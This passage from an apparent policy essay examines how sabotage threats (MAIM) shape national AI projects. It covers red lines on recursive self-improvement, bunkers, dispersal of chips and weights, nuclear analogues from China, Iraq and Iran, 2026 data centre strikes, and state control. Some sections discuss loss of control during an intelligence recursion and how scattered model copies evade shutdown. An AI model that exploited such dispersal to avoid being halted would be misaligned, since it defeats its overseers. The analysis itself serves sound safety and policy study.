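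The rival has to notice the recursion, become confident enough to act, decide to attack and carry out the attack. Suppose this takes six weeks. A three-week recursion would finish before the attack, but a government that added two months of testing would leave the project exposed for more than five weeks. If the recursion lasted a year, the project would be exposed for over ten months even without the testing, and skipping the tests would reduce the exposure by less than a fifth. The temptation to skip tests is therefore greatest when the recursion is short, because skipping them may let the project finish before anyone can react. A long recursion weakens Mazarr's objection, but there is still a steady incentive to hurry because the hazard continues month after month.

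Rivals might need less than six weeks to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, and an attack prepared in advance needs only an order. If a recursion turns out to be too fast to stop in time, they suggest that states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider safety margin and use inspections to check compliance. But the earlier the line, the more ordinary research lies beyond it, and the longer a project that crosses it has to operate under threat.

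Red lines are harder to draw when AI takes over research gradually. A laboratory could hand over first the coding, then the running of experiments, then the choice of what to try next, while using the same chips and the same amount of electricity. Its rivals might see no change when people left the process and recursive self-improvement began. The more research a laboratory has already automated, the less time it needs to finish and the less warning others get.

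The safety work that a government would skip at this stage is the hardest to do later. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. Developers cannot repeatedly test its later stages at full scale without risking that loss of control, and they may have only one chance to get it right.

### Why hardening competes with speed

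A government that could protect its data centre first would be able to take its time afterwards, but protection is slow. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so the owner would have to bury it. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard data centre, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, including money that would otherwise buy chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a difficult engineering problem, and refitting the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and insiders and hackers could still attack the site once it opened.

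If an ordinary data centre takes eighteen months to build, a buried one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. Hendrycks and Khoja report that critics of MAIM think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so a country that waited for its bunker could fall years behind. It could keep working above ground while it dug, but it would then be paying for two sites and doing the dangerous work at the unprotected one.

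Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose sabotage threats, also want states to reach formal understandings not to fortify large data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They warn that even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that hardened its project while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and give others grounds for stronger measures.

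For those who favor deterring a race with threats of sabotage, the expense of hardening a project against attack is an advantage, because it takes resources away from research and slows even a state that is determined to race. But a state that agrees not to fortify its project can still try to escape the threat by finishing before an attack comes. A bunker would make more months of testing worthwhile by lowering the risk of attack during that time, but it would also take away whatever power the threat had to stop the project.

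Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that inspections would lower the risk of attack without the need to build underground, since a rival that can see a project is harmless has no reason to attack it. They fear that a race among heavily hardened, secret projects would lead to panic. Their bargain is therefore much more attractive with inspections. A government that leaves its data centres open to attack but has no reliable way to prove its good behaviour has accepted a lasting risk, and its best remaining protection may be to finish early. Mazarr would rather have the United States harden and disperse its AI systems, as part of a strategy that replaces threats of attack with mutual restraint.

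### China's decision to test in 1964

China built its first atomic bomb while the United States was considering whether to destroy the programme. Mao Zedong had authorised the work in January 1955, and the Soviet Union helped with it. Shen and Xia record in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960, a significant setback but far too late to halt the programme. The quarrel with Moscow also gave Beijing a second possible attacker, one that had helped to build the nuclear complex and knew where every site was. According to the Nuclear Museum, China feared an attack on these sites and ordered a new, secret facility.

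Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified files to reconstruct the American debate over China's nuclear program. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, listed ways to coerce China into a nuclear test ban. The options included sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a blockade, conventional air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In July an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China together, but he played down the danger. In September American officials discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. President Kennedy asked him whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, would probably be shot down on the way.

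That December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional bombing campaign. They judged it feasible but recommended that the government also consider using nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson recount that he thought an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. (Iraq hid its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.) He also rightly doubted that the Americans had found all the targets. Their analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in the north-west, where the Americans believed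 that work was behind schedule. As late as 26 August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year.

On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than attack it alone and without provocation, and Johnson approved the decision that day. They left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or of acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action.

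Chinese leaders could not read these files, but they had other reasons to worry. Planes from Taiwan had been photographing the mainland since 1961. In August 1963 Kennedy told reporters that he would like to take steps to make a nuclear-armed China less likely. Burr and Richelson also describe magazine columns from that autumn in which Stewart Alsop, a journalist with access to the president, wrote that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means necessary. Beijing therefore had public evidence of a threat but no good way to judge how serious it was, as the first premise of the backfire argument requires. It could not have known that Washington had just decided against a unilateral strike.

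On 16 and 17 September, immediately after that American decision, the Chinese commission in charge of the bomb met to discuss when to test it. Premier Zhou Enlai then gave Mao three options in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964). China could test between mid-October and early November, or wait until April or May 1965 and combine the test with trials of a bomb dropped from an aircraft. If strategic considerations called for it, China could instead postpone the test to fit in with building a second set of bases and producing missiles and warheads. This last option resembles hardening first and finishing later, and it is the only one Zhou linked to strategy.

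Mao chose the early date, and ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from M. Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese military strategy, gives his reason: "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier." The remark fits a wish for prestige and political effect as well as it fits a wish to deter an attack as soon as possible. Neither the remark nor Zhou's letter mentions testing the bomb before the United States could strike.

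Technical readiness explains most of the timing of the test. Burr and Richelson date the first satisfactory enriched uranium to January 1964, the first nuclear components to April, a successful full-scale simulation to June and the assembly of the test device to 19 August. Zhou wanted a decision by 24 September and said that preparations would take at least twenty days. That made 14 October the earliest possible date, and the bomb exploded on 16 October.

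The exact date depended on smaller matters. According to ThePrint, the leaders moved the test from early to mid-October to avoid the foreign dignitaries visiting for China's national day, and then waited for good weather. The State Department had announced on 29 September that a test might be near, so Beijing could tell that the Americans were watching. The leaders probably did not expect bombers at any moment, since they were willing to delay the test because of visitors.

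Fear of attack may therefore explain, at most, why China tested its bomb in October rather than the following spring, about six months sooner in a programme that had run for nearly ten years. It explains much better why China wanted the bomb at all. On the day of the test, the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) presented the bomb as a defence against American nuclear threats. An American study from October 1963, which the National Security Archive has published, likewise recognised that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory.

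The early date does not seem to have reduced testing either, because the team had rehearsed with all the components in August, before the commission debated the date. The case offers little evidence that a threatened government will work less carefully to finish sooner, but a single programme that already had a finished device cannot rule it out.

Finishing before an attack did not make China safe either, because the device that exploded in October was not a usable weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *1965 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) dates China's first, very limited ability to deliver a nuclear strike to May 1965, when a bomber dropped the second test device. For seven months everyone knew that China could make a nuclear explosion, but it could not retaliate with one. Burr and Richelson show that some people saw this as an opportunity. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded strikes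 before the mainland could deliver its weapons. In November the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that Chinese nuclear sites would be worth targeting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. President Johnson avoided a war with China, so the programme stayed safe in those months largely because of American restraint.

China's precautions show fear of attack more clearly than its choice of date does. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al.* (1964), written five days before the test, Zhou asked the General Staff to take charge of air defence and had another official oversee secrecy and the removal of records, equipment and instruments. Li Danhui (2000), in *毛澤東的安全戰略思路及其轉變 1964–65*, a study of Mao's security thinking, dates Mao's decision to change China's defence strategy to 1964 and attributes it partly to the growing American military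 presence in South Vietnam.

The second set of bases in Zhou's letter dates from the same period as the Third Front, a campaign that began in 1964 to build up industry far from the coast. Meyskens attributes the campaign to fear that a few American or Soviet air raids or nuclear strikes could destroy Chinese industry, and counts nearly 400 state enterprises that moved inland from coastal cities. Mao tested the bomb without waiting for the new bases, but China kept paying for this kind of protection through the Third Front, which took nearly 40 per cent of the country's capital construction budget between 1964 and 1980.

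## Scattering and hiding a project under threat

A government that can neither finish its AI project before an attack nor wait years for a bunker may still try to keep any single attack from ending the project. China moved factories inland with the same aim. A government can spread the work over many sites, hide from rivals where the sites are or what happens there, and keep spares so that work can continue elsewhere if one site fails.

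A project can have redundancy, concealment or dispersal without the others. A company that backs up its models in two well-known data centres has redundancy but hides nothing. A single secret laboratory is concealed, but an attacker who finds it can destroy everything. If a training run needs all the chips at ten sites, spreading them out adds no redundancy and may help a saboteur, who can stop the run by attacking any one site.

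### What has to stay in one place

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split each model across a group of chips that exchange partial results many times in each training step. A signal takes about five thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If a model has 100 layers and the chips exchange results four times per layer, placing the chips that far apart would add two seconds to each step, and they would sit idle much of the time. Developers therefore keep each group in one building.

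Whole groups can be much further apart. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the groups combine their changes to the weights at the end of each step. A fast cable between cities can carry that traffic. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a training run spread over several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta so that both could work on the same model.

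Researchers have also found ways to exchange less data. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with the others'. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard and colleagues (2025) sent the changes in pieces while training continued. This cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, and models with a few billion parameters performed about as well as before.

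The company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet in late 2024, using machines on three continents. In 2025 it also used scattered machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Later that year, however, it trained its next, much larger model on 512 chips in a single cluster. Developers apparently still prefer to train in one place when they are free to choose. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet took roughly a thousandth of the computing power used for the leading models.

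A project can hide its training by spreading it over many small sites, but at present it would struggle to hide a run at the largest scale this way. In *Could Decentralized Training Solve AI's Power Problem?* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites. Each site would still draw around 400 megawatts, as much as a large town, and would need high-capacity cables to the others. Analysts with satellite pictures could probably find most of the sites.

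Copies of a finished model are much easier to scatter than a training run, because each copy needs only a small group of chips and can work by itself. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of these copies do the research. They could run in dozens of ordinary data centres, although the experiments they design would still need large clusters.

The weights are the easiest part of a project to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy that in under half an hour, and a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Some parts of a project therefore stay vulnerable longer than others. An attacker can destroy the chips for as long as they are in a known building, but has little hope of destroying the weights once someone has copied them to a few other places.

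Suppose an attacker strikes every site a project has, with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the project keeps everything at one site, it has an 80 per cent chance of losing its only copy of the weights. If it keeps a copy at each of ten sites and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing every copy is 11 per cent. But it can expect to lose 80 per cent of its chips in either case.

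### How scattering and hiding affect safety

Keeping copies of the weights at more sites gives thieves more places to steal them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centres as tempting targets for countries such as China and Russia, which may want to steal from them as well as sabotage them. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the weakest site. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year, a project with ten sites has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft.

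Sites also differ in how well their owners protect them. A government that disperses in a hurry will probably rent space in buildings it did not design and must share with other tenants. Lawfare proposes minimum standards for such buildings, covering access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. It notes that the United States has fewer tools for protecting data centres overseas, where its regulators have no jurisdiction, and that a company choosing an overseas site on price alone may lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves.

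Spreading a project across more sites requires more technicians with access to the machines, while the number of people who understand the model's dangers stays the same. A safety team that could watch one cluster closely has to divide its attention among ten. The copies of the model may also diverge if several sites train them separately, as they might have to when an attack cuts the cables between them. Testing one copy would then reveal little about the others.

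Scattering a project also makes its model harder to shut down. Operators can cut the power to an AI system that starts to behave dangerously in one building, but if it is running in thirty buildings under a dozen operators, someone has to reach all of them, and missing a single copy may let the dangerous behavior resume. The project could install a central switch that halts every site at once, but a saboteur who captured the switch could use it too, so a government that fears sabotage has a reason not to build one.

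Concealment also prevents independent testers, safety regulators and foreign inspectors from checking the work, because they cannot examine a site they don't know about. Dispersal alone doesn't have to prevent these checks, since a government can publish a list of thirty sites and invite inspectors to all of them.

Redundancy does the least harm of the three. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the American government treat "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep running through attacks and accidents, as a matter of national importance. Spare transformers and cooling pumps help achieve this without adding copies of a model. They may also help safety a little, because a project that can survive a setback has less reason to rush.

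### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Two wars in 2026 showed how owners of data centres respond to attack. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations.

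According to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), AWS concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. The buildings were out of use for months, but data with a copy in another region survived.

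In October, after Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, Ukraine attacked Russian ones. Drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, between 8 and 11 October, then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three within four days, according to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Redundancy planned for accidents may fail in a war, because accidents tend to disable one site at a time, while an attacker can target several.

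Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied countries, which limited the damage from Russian strikes, but Russian law keeps data inside Russia. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Yandex permanently lost 2.84 per cent of its customers' data and then changed its default backup settings.

Nobody outside Yandex seems sure what happened to the company's three supercomputers, which train its language models. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later Yandex denied any damage. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that the company had moved the machines to new sites and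 that they would go on training models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) adds that the company called the new sites more secure. Udinmwen's article, in mid-November, still describes the supercomputers as damaged. An attacker may be just as unsure how far it has set a rival back.

In *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026), Russia's minister for digital development outlines plans to protect Yandex's other sites with the defence ministry's help.

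These attacks were wartime strikes on infrastructure, not sabotage threats in the sense of MAIM, and Martin cites one estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the leading countries in AI. The United Arab Emirates is a closer example, because a threat has changed the plans for a site there that Iran has not hit. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States launched a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, planned to cover ten square miles. In March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional facilities of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, and Iran explicitly threatened the campus.

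By September, six people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of the single campus. According to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), builders would go ahead with the first stage, strengthened against air attack, and probably scatter the rest. Officials were considering underground halls, interceptors, jamming equipment and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the company building the campus, said that work was on schedule.

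This supports the third premise of the backfire argument, that a targeted state changes how it runs its project, but only the part about dispersal. No report suggests that the Emirates have sped up the project or cut any safety work. The campus will mostly run models that American companies developed, so its owners have little safety work to cut.

### Iraq before and after Osirak

The evidence on how an attack affects a dangerous research programme over many years comes from nuclear history. Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor from France in the mid-1970s, and the French called it Osirak. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had the right to inspect the reactor, and French technicians worked at the site. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

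Sabotage came before the air strike. In April 1979 a bomb in a French port wrecked parts of the reactor core awaiting shipment, and in June 1980 assassins in Paris killed an Egyptian scientist who worked for the programme. Writers generally attribute both attacks to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Saddam Hussein responded by giving his senior scientists cars and cash. In October 1980 Mossad's director reportedly told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that covert action could not stop the Iraqis and only an air strike would. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

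In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses Iraqi sources to compare Iraq's nuclear programme before and after the strike. She finds that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, but had no organised weapons programme until the attack prompted it to start one. In September 1981 Saddam freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so his figures are better evidence that the programme grew than of how much it grew.

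Iraq also changed its methods. A reactor is large, conspicuous and dependent on foreign suppliers, so Jafar's teams turned to gaseous diffusion and to electromagnetic separation, an inefficient technique from the Manhattan Project that uses huge magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. Iraqi engineers could make much of the equipment at home, and foreign governments were not looking for a technique that everyone else had abandoned. The teams built one separation plant at Tarmiya and began a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared material at Tuwaitha, the old reactor site, while secret work went on in other buildings there.

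Iraq's concealment of its nuclear program worked well against air power. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition's target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, records that UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

Iraq had also tried to rush. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it expected an attack and ordered a crash effort to build one bomb within months. Its engineers planned to extract highly enriched uranium from French and Soviet reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. They would have had to finish before inspectors noticed the fuel was missing. Coalition bombing ended the effort in January 1991.

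The Iraqi bomb might have been dangerous to its own makers. Inspectors who had studied the design told Gary Milhollin, for *Building Saddam Hussein's Bomb* (1992), that its core held so much uranium that it would be close to going off even on the workbench. One inspector thought a rifle bullet could set it off and would not have wanted to be nearby if it fell off a desk.

Haste and secrecy may have made Iraq's bomb design unsafe, but its designers had never tested a bomb, and inexperience alone might explain why the design used too much uranium. Secrecy did deprive them of outside experts who could have pointed out the danger. The crash effort is better evidence on speed, since a government that expected an attack within months chose to hurry, and it chose the route that inspectors were most likely to discover.

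Defenders of the strike say that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett (2004) argues this in *The Israeli Bombing of Osiraq Reconsidered*, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Defenders add that without the strike, Saddam might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait.

The time Israel gained from the strike depends on how soon Osirak could have produced enough material for a weapon. Begin acted on a worst-case estimate that Iraq could have a weapon in one or two years, though his head of military intelligence thought it would need five to ten years to produce the material. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who saw the damaged reactor in 1982, said that collecting enough plutonium there would have taken decades. The strike gained Israel most of a decade if Begin was right, but if Wilson was right, it gained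 almost nothing and created the programme it was meant to prevent. In Braut-Hegghammer's judgement, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability by 1991 despite gross inefficiency, and only a war and years of intrusive inspections stopped it.

Hiding so much before 1991 also left Iraq unable to convince other governments later that it had given up its weapons programmes. The United States invaded in 2003 partly over weapons that inspectors then failed to find.

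### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was already partly hidden and deeply buried when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. The United States joined later in the 12-day campaign. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began. By the agency's measure, this would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to weapons grade, which is usually around 90 per cent.

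The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating. But Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has never told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium. By November 2026, the agency had gone almost a year and a half without being able to account for it. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station.

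The IAEA has also been unable to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which the campaign also hit.

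Work has continued at other deep sites. The Washington Post reported in September 2025, based on satellite images, that Iran was expanding a tunnel complex under a mountain near its enrichment plant at Natanz. Nobody outside Iran has established the complex's purpose. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that war broke out again on 28 February 2026 and that attackers again hit nuclear sites.

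The governments involved disagree about who ended the inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a return. Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from PressTV, part of Iranian state television. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, so the strikes did not start the trend. But inspectors were due at the new plant on the day the bombing began, and they have not been there since.

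These events show that an attack can destroy most of a programme's visible machinery and leave the attackers knowing less about what remains. They do not establish that Iran is building a weapon. A government that wants to avoid further strikes now has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is, even if it has no plans to use it.

Two countries are a small sample, but *Attacking the Atom* (Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2011) covers attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. It found that some attacks delayed the target's programme, though the effects were modest and uneven. Their earlier paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), examines when states attacked such programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. An attack was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign-policy interests differed sharply,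 and when the target was highly autocratic. The prospect of military retaliation did little to discourage attackers, which suggests that governments cannot rely on it for protection. But the targets in that study had no nuclear weapons, so this finding may not apply to the United States and China, which both have them.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Model weights, like enriched uranium, take long and expensive work to produce and can outlast the facility that made them. Chips are like enrichment plants, because an owner who loses them needs years to replace them and cannot easily buy more under export controls.

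Unlike uranium, however, a model's weights can be copied. Moving part of Iran's 441 kilograms of uranium to another tunnel doesn't create more of it, so inspectors who find and weigh the whole stock know that the danger from it is under control. Inspectors who recover a set of weights can never be sure that they have every copy, and satellite pictures would not help them. After an attack on an AI project, inspectors would permanently face the difficulty that the IAEA has in accounting for Iran's stock.

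An AI model is also quicker to hide than a nuclear programme. Iraq needed most of a decade to set up its secret plants, while an AI developer can move its weights in an afternoon. A government could therefore wait until the threat looked serious and still save its model. This supports sceptics who doubt that threats of sabotage work late in a project, because a strike would destroy computing power but leave the attacker's rival with the model. It also weakens the case for dispersing early, since a government would gain little by taking on the extra risk of theft years before it had to.

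Computing power limits what the owner can do with a rescued model. After losing its large clusters, a project could still run some copies and retrain them a little, but it probably could not train a much bigger successor. Hidden programmes tend to work with inferior equipment, as Iraq's did when it used slow magnets to enrich uranium. The delay benefits the attacker, but the attacker can no longer see how the remaining work proceeds, at a stage when the model may already be dangerous and the safety team may have lost the machines it used for testing.

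A project could keep some of its sites abroad, beyond the reach of an attack at home, as Ukraine did with its data. Brookings warns that the host government may have legal powers to demand access and gains leverage over the project's owner. Brookings also observes that location matters much less for training than for answering users' questions, because users notice delay. A government could keep its most dangerous training runs at home and put only ordinary services abroad. Underground halls, jammers and air defences cost a great deal and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones.

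### When dispersal could calm a rivalry

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines, so that neither could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. Many strategists think this made war less likely, since each side knew it could wait out a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on that history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever path its development takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

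Dispersing a project is an obvious way to get that kind of resilience. If no attack can end the project, a rival gains less by attacking and the project's owner gains less by rushing. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that once AI work depends on hundreds of targets, neither the United States nor China could hit them all without using nuclear weapons. A conventional strike would then bring retaliation without stopping the other side's AI work.

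The attack-hazard model illustrates how much dispersal could help. Suppose that dispersal cuts the hazard from 5 per cent a month to 1 per cent, but makes safety work a third slower because the teams are scattered. The government would then spend 24 months on safety instead of 11 and, despite the slower work, the risk of catastrophe it accepts would fall from 4.6 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

Theft could cancel the gain. With ten sites and the 2 per cent yearly chance of theft at each site used earlier, the project has about a one in three chance of losing its weights during those 24 months. If a thief who skipped the testing ran a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, theft would add more than six percentage points to the total risk. Dispersal makes AI safer only if every site is well guarded, and a government scattering its chips under threat would struggle to guard them all.

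Like a bunker, dispersal makes the threat of sabotage less effective at stopping the project, so a rival might attack before the new sites are ready.

Openness probably matters more than the number of sites. American and Soviet officials could count each other's submarines, and later agreed on limits, even though they could not find the boats at sea. A government could similarly declare its AI data centres and admit inspectors, while relying on having many of them for protection. If it also hides the sites, its rivals have to guess how far it has got, and they may assume the worst, as Begin did about Osirak.

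## Military and intelligence control of threatened AI projects

Private companies build most of the world's leading AI models, but they cannot respond militarily to a missile strike or arrest a foreign spy. A government that expects an attack on one of these companies has to decide how much of its work to take over. That decision affects safety because it determines who may test a model, who may object to its release and who hears about its failures.

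### Why a threatened company needs the state

A company cannot deter a foreign government by threatening to retaliate, because it has no military and American law forbids it even to break into the computers that are attacking it. It can screen job applicants, but it cannot tap a suspected spy's phone or read the classified intelligence that might show which engineer a foreign service has approached. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights.

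Even a government willing to give in to a sabotage threat needs some control over its AI developers. It has to know what they are training, have the legal power to make them stop, and convince the rival that they have stopped. Otherwise the rival has little reason to honour its coercive assurance, the promise not to punish a state that complies. Inspectors and a legal power to halt training would be enough for this. A government that means to resist the threat wants more control, because it has to guard the project, hide its progress and decide how to respond to an attack.

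### Degrees of control

The table shows the likely effects of four arrangements, from the loosest control to the tightest. The wording of a particular order or contract could change these effects.

| Form of control | Who can test the model | Who can publish or complain | Who can stop a launch | Race at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules and cleared staff | The company and outsiders it approves | Staff, if they reveal no protected details | The company | Continues |
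| Contracts for government use | The company and the government customer | Staff, except about secret uses | The company, though the customer can go elsewhere | Continues, with contracts as an extra prize |
| Compulsory powers | Anyone the government orders or allows to | Depends on the order | The government | Continues unless the government directs chips to one developer |
| One classified national project | Cleared staff only | Staff, through internal channels only | The project's leaders and the head of government | Ends, if the government can enforce its monopoly |

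Security rules interfere least with safety work, but they could still force out some of the people best able to find a flaw in a model. American security clearances generally require citizenship, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a large share of the top researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals.

Under a contract, a developer can still refuse a use it considers unsafe. But the customer can then buy from a competitor, so one company's refusal protects the public only if the others refuse too. If the model fails in secret military use, outside researchers may never learn of it.

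In the United States, the government's main power to compel companies comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and make companies accept contracts that serve national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use it to take so many chips that nobody outside its own project could train a leading model. No company would have to change owners. People disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

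Governments can also use compulsion to promote safety. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their plans and safety test results, but it did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In a single classified project, independent testers lose access unless the government clears them, and researchers cannot publish their doubts. Managers can hide accidents from the public, as managers of Soviet weapons programmes did. The project's leaders also have no competitor whose more careful work might embarrass them.

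### The case for a single project

The main safety argument for merging a country's AI developers is that it would end the race between them. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. With full enmity and μ = 1, as in the earlier example, five American companies and one Chinese project would face an 83 per cent chance of disaster. Merging the five companies would reduce it to 50 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because American companies do not consider each other's success as bad as a disaster.

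A merged project could also apply one set of safety limits, and no domestic developer could gain an advantage over another by testing less. Competition weakens the limits companies set for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

If the project was well ahead of foreign rivals, it could spend part of its lead on safety, so the benefit depends on the size of the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A project three months ahead can spend three months on extra tests before its rival catches up, but the government in the attack-hazard model wanted more than eleven months of safety work even at a 5 per cent monthly hazard. The merger might lengthen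 the lead by pooling chips and researchers, but it would cause delay while companies with different tools and methods learned to work together.

The most direct benefit of military or intelligence control is better protection of the model's weights. Counterintelligence officers could vet the staff, and thieves would have one well-guarded site to target instead of ten commercial ones. The government could also more easily keep the model off the internet. A thief may skip the remaining tests, so preventing theft helps safety even if the project's own testing stays the same.

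### What a safe national project would require

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should merge its AI developers into a government project. She asks what such a project would need, and most of the measures she proposes would replace checks that secrecy would remove.

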